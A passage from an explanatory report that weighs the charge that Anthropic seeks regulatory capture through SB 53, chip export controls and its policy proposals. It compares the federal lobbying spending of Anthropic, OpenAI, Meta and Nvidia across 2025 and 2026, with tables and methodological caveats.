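Sacks's best reply is that a law's indirect effects can be larger than its direct ones. A leading developer's endorsement makes it easier for other states to pass their own laws, some of which may have lower thresholds. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, but it also targeted the largest developers. SB 53 may also have helped Anthropic against large rivals that had published less about their safety testing, because they had more work to do to comply. That advantage would come at the expense of companies such as Meta and xAI rather than start-ups.

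### Chip export controls

Anthropic's private interest is easier to see in chip export controls. It buys advanced chips in large numbers and competes with Chinese developers. Controls that keep chips out of China weaken those competitors and may also leave more chips for American buyers, as the GAIN AI Act was meant to do. Nvidia had an equally clear interest in opposing the controls.

Amodei's main evidence against a selfish motive is that Anthropic refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. He says no other leading AI developer does this and that it cost Anthropic "significant short-term revenue", though he gives no figure. A company that cared only about sales would not have turned these customers away. But the ban may also protect Anthropic's business, because some of them could have used Claude to help build competing models.

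If Anthropic is right about the importance of computing power, limits on chip exports could both protect American security and make Anthropic richer. The charge of regulatory capture therefore depends on whether the limits work, and showing that Anthropic profits from them does not answer that.

### The accusers' own interests

Sacks faced a version of the same charge. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests in Silicon Valley. If state laws hurt start-ups as badly as he said, blocking them would raise the value of many companies in which he and Craft had invested. A financial interest doesn't make either his argument or Anthropic's wrong. The article also asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of a technology while spending billions to advance it.

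The two sides argued again in August 2026. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed the leading developers and favoured smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training spending and model capabilities. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He said AI models would wait for approval while China imposed no such delay. He added that Amodei considered advanced AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself considered it "too powerful to centralize".

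Sacks's point about centralisation is more serious than his point about paperwork, because a rule can exempt every start-up and still give a government agency and a few approved companies control over the most capable systems. Kahn thinks the fear of lost competition is overdone. He writes that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training an advanced model, so the comparison is reassuring mainly about companies that use AI models rather than build them.

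Some people who want strong regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Effects and motives

Sacks made one claim about what Anthropic's policies do and another about why the company supports them. Researchers can test the first with business records that show what developers spend to comply, how many new ones enter the market, and whether investors avoid companies approaching the threshold. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so these effects have had little time to appear, and the law's text makes large ones unlikely.

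Business records can't reveal motives, because a sincere company and a cynical one might endorse the same law. A company can also be sincerely worried and notice that a rule would help it. Better evidence would be internal documents, beliefs that predate the commercial interest, or positions that cost the company money.

Some evidence of the last two kinds favours Anthropic. Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat experiment in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI and before Anthropic existed, so they did not invent their concern to sell Claude. Anthropic also angered an administration that could award or withhold large contracts. But its reputation for caution has commercial value. Albergotti suggested in 2025 that Anthropic's stance might attract AI researchers and put it in a better position under the next president.

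The evidence for a cynical motive is weaker. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly denied it, but a second-hand remark from unnamed people is weak evidence either way.

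The word "fear-mongering" also implies that the warnings were exaggerated. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had treated the company's warnings as a tactic, said people should "take this seriously". He was speaking about one model, but it was a significant concession.

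### The dispute in 2026

Relations broke down in February 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on a contract because the company objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". A judge blocked Trump's order in March, and Amodei met the White House chief of staff in April. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) described the meeting as a sign of better relations. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's own models, temporarily restricting foreign access to Fable 5.

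Sacks had left his White House post in March to co-chair the president's science and technology council. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they were worried, they should slow down voluntarily, without asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability and market pressure were enough to discipline them.

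Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei published new proposals on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block training or releases. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument is stronger against these proposals than against SB 53, because audits and approvals cost more than publishing a safety framework. How much stronger it is depends on whether Congress would exempt smaller developers, as California did. The waiting period, however, would mainly slow companies that use their newest models to build better ones, including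 Anthropic.

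## How did Anthropic's spending compare with that of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia?

Anthropic reported spending slightly more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in 2025, a little under two-thirds as much as Nvidia, and about an eighth as much as Meta. In the first half of 2026, it reported spending more than Nvidia and over a quarter as much as Meta. These totals cover every issue each company lobbied on, so they don't measure spending on state AI laws or chip exports alone.

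### The 2025 totals

*Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, gives annual totals for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The eight companies it covers, which do not include Anthropic, spent $71 million in total. The table adds Anthropic's in-house total and the quarterly amounts, in millions of dollars.

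| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 8% | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 673% | about 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.46 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.13 | 335% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | about 1.76 | 2.99 | 70% | 0.56 | about 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Most of the quarterly amounts come from Axios or the filings. OpenAI's second-quarter figure is its annual total minus the other three quarters. Nvidia's first-quarter figure is calculated from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), which reports that the company's spending rose 37 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026.

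In 2025, Meta spent 8.4 times as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying, Nvidia spent 1.6 times as much, and OpenAI spent about 4 percent less. Relative to revenue, Anthropic spent more than Meta, whose 2025 revenue of about $200 billion was nearly 30 times the $7 billion annual rate that Anthropic had reached by October.

Anthropic's lobbying spending quickly caught up with OpenAI's. In the second quarter of 2024, OpenAI spent $460,000 and Anthropic $150,000, according to Axios (2024). Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was debating the moratorium, but OpenAI was slightly ahead again by the fourth quarter.

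Nvidia's lobbying spending probably grew less than its reported totals did. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Four quarters at that rate come to $640,000, which was its total for the year. Nvidia's registration as an employer of its own lobbyists took effect only on 31 March 2025. The 2024 total therefore seems to consist only of outside firms' fees, and some of the increase may reflect work by employees that Nvidia had not previously had to report.

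Nvidia's jump within 2025 is harder to explain that way. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* reports that Nvidia's spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter to $1.9 million in the third. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, first appeared in Anthropic's filings that same quarter.

### What each company listed

OpenAI disclosed the least detail. Its fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* lists AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, but names no bill or rule. It shows that four lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Labor departments. It does not show whether OpenAI lobbied on state AI laws or chip exports.

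In its fourth-quarter filing, Nvidia named specific legislation only on trade, according to the list of subjects reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site. The measures it named include the Chip Security Act, the annual defence bill "including S.A. 3505" (the amendment that carried the GAIN AI Act), and the law that authorises export controls. For energy, quantum computing, competition policy and chip design, Nvidia wrote that no specific legislation was pending.

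Anthropic had listed the same amendment a quarter earlier. The two companies were on opposite sides, but their entries for it are almost identical.

Meta lobbied on the broadest range of issues of the four companies. Axios (2025) reported that in the second quarter these included AI, misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade, children's online safety and the liability of online platforms for what users post. By the fourth quarter they also included AI regulation and AI chip exports. Issue One counted 89 Meta lobbyists in 2025, roughly one for every six members of Congress. Anthropic had five in-house lobbyists by the end of the year.

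### Where the other companies stood

OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared, it proposed that the White House offer protection from state AI laws to developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It later lobbied for Trump's December order against state AI laws. On chips, OpenAI's March proposals kept the Diffusion Rule's three tiers and its ban on sales to China, but would have let more friendly countries into the top tier. It does not appear to have taken a public position on the GAIN AI Act.

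The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Meta has no documented position on chip exports. As a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, it might have gained from the priority the GAIN AI Act would have given American customers, but that does not show what its lobbyists asked for.

Nvidia opposed both the Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act. It does not seem to have commented publicly on the moratorium while H.R. 1 was before Congress. In December 2025, when House leaders were trying to revive preemption, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

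Of the four companies, only Anthropic had a documented position against the moratorium. On chip export controls, its position was closer to OpenAI's than to Nvidia's.

### Why the totals are not like for like

Unlike Meta, Anthropic lobbied almost entirely on AI. If Meta devoted 12 percent of its lobbying spending to AI, it matched Anthropic's entire total, and the true share was probably higher. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and ranks Microsoft, Meta and Google as the biggest spenders. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how each company divided its spending among issues.

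Companies can also choose whether their quarterly reports use the LDA's definition of lobbying (Method A) or the one in section 162(e) of the tax code (Method C), which identifies the lobbying costs that a business cannot deduct from its taxable income. In their filings for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) used Method A and Nvidia (2026) used Method C. Each probably used the same method in 2025, since switching means tracking costs differently, but either could have switched at the start of 2026.

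Unlike the LDA definition, the tax definition includes lobbying on state legislation and advertising that urges the public to support or oppose a bill. But it is narrower when a company lobbies the executive branch on matters other than legislation, because it covers only contacts with White House staff and the most senior officials elsewhere, such as cabinet secretaries and their immediate deputies.

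Nvidia's reporting method could make its total look either too high or too low beside Anthropic's. Suppose a company spends $100,000 fighting a state bill and another $100,000 trying to persuade the political appointee who runs BIS to loosen a licensing rule. It would report the first sum and probably not the second under Method C, but only the second under Method A.

The difference in definitions is unlikely to change the order of Nvidia and Anthropic. Nvidia would fall below Anthropic only if at least $1.8 million of its total, about 37 percent, was spending that the LDA definition excludes. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is much less certain because their totals differ by only $140,000 and both depend on good-faith estimates of costs such as staff time.

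### Spending outside the totals

Trade associations lobby for their members and file their own reports. Nvidia belonged to several in 2025, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet. TechNet spent $570,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of that year. A member's total may include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying, but the association's full spending appears only in its own reports. Nvidia says membership does not mean it agrees with an association's position, so adding a share of TechNet's spending to Nvidia's total would be misleading.

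The LDA's definition of lobbying does not cover state lobbying, though the companies were also active in the states. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI backing rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported a bill that would limit AI developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported one that would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans.

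Campaign contributions are much larger than these lobbying sums. Issue One reported that by the spring of 2026 the technology industry had contributed more than $190 million to its super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate that spending with candidates. In 2025, Issue One reported that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own.

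Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is almost 13 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. Amodei separately gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

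Some of this money went into a New York race. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, attacked Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher.

### The trend in 2026

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew faster in 2026 than OpenAI's, Meta's or Nvidia's. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from the filings, Axios and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

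| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 13.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.53 |
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.54 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta spent 3.7 times as much as Anthropic in those six months, down from 8.4 times in the first half of 2025. The ratio fell almost entirely because Anthropic spent more, since Meta's spending fell only about 5 percent.

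Much of Anthropic's new lobbying concerned its own disputes with the government. Its first-quarter filing has a separate defence page and lists military procurement, "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes this as the heart of the company's conflict with the Pentagon. The filing names seven lobbyists, three of them new, including Benjamin Merkel, formerly President Biden's liaison to the Senate. In the second quarter, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models, the company's lobbyists also met Treasury officials, according to Axios.

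Anthropic and Nvidia both continued to lobby on chip exports, and their first-quarter filings named the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill to restrict chip sales to China. Nvidia also listed the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, and its lobbyists contacted the National Security Council and the Treasury as well as the Commerce Department. But Nvidia's spending stayed close to $1.3 million a quarter, well below its peak in the third quarter of 2025.

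Companies reported their third-quarter lobbying in October. Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

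POGO's figure is probably too high to compare with the in-house totals. A 23 percent rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' in-house totals for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO probably added the outside firms' income, as the Washington Examiner seems to have done for 2025. If the same proportion held in the third quarter, the three companies' in-house totals would be about $5.4 million, roughly 40 percent more than a year earlier.
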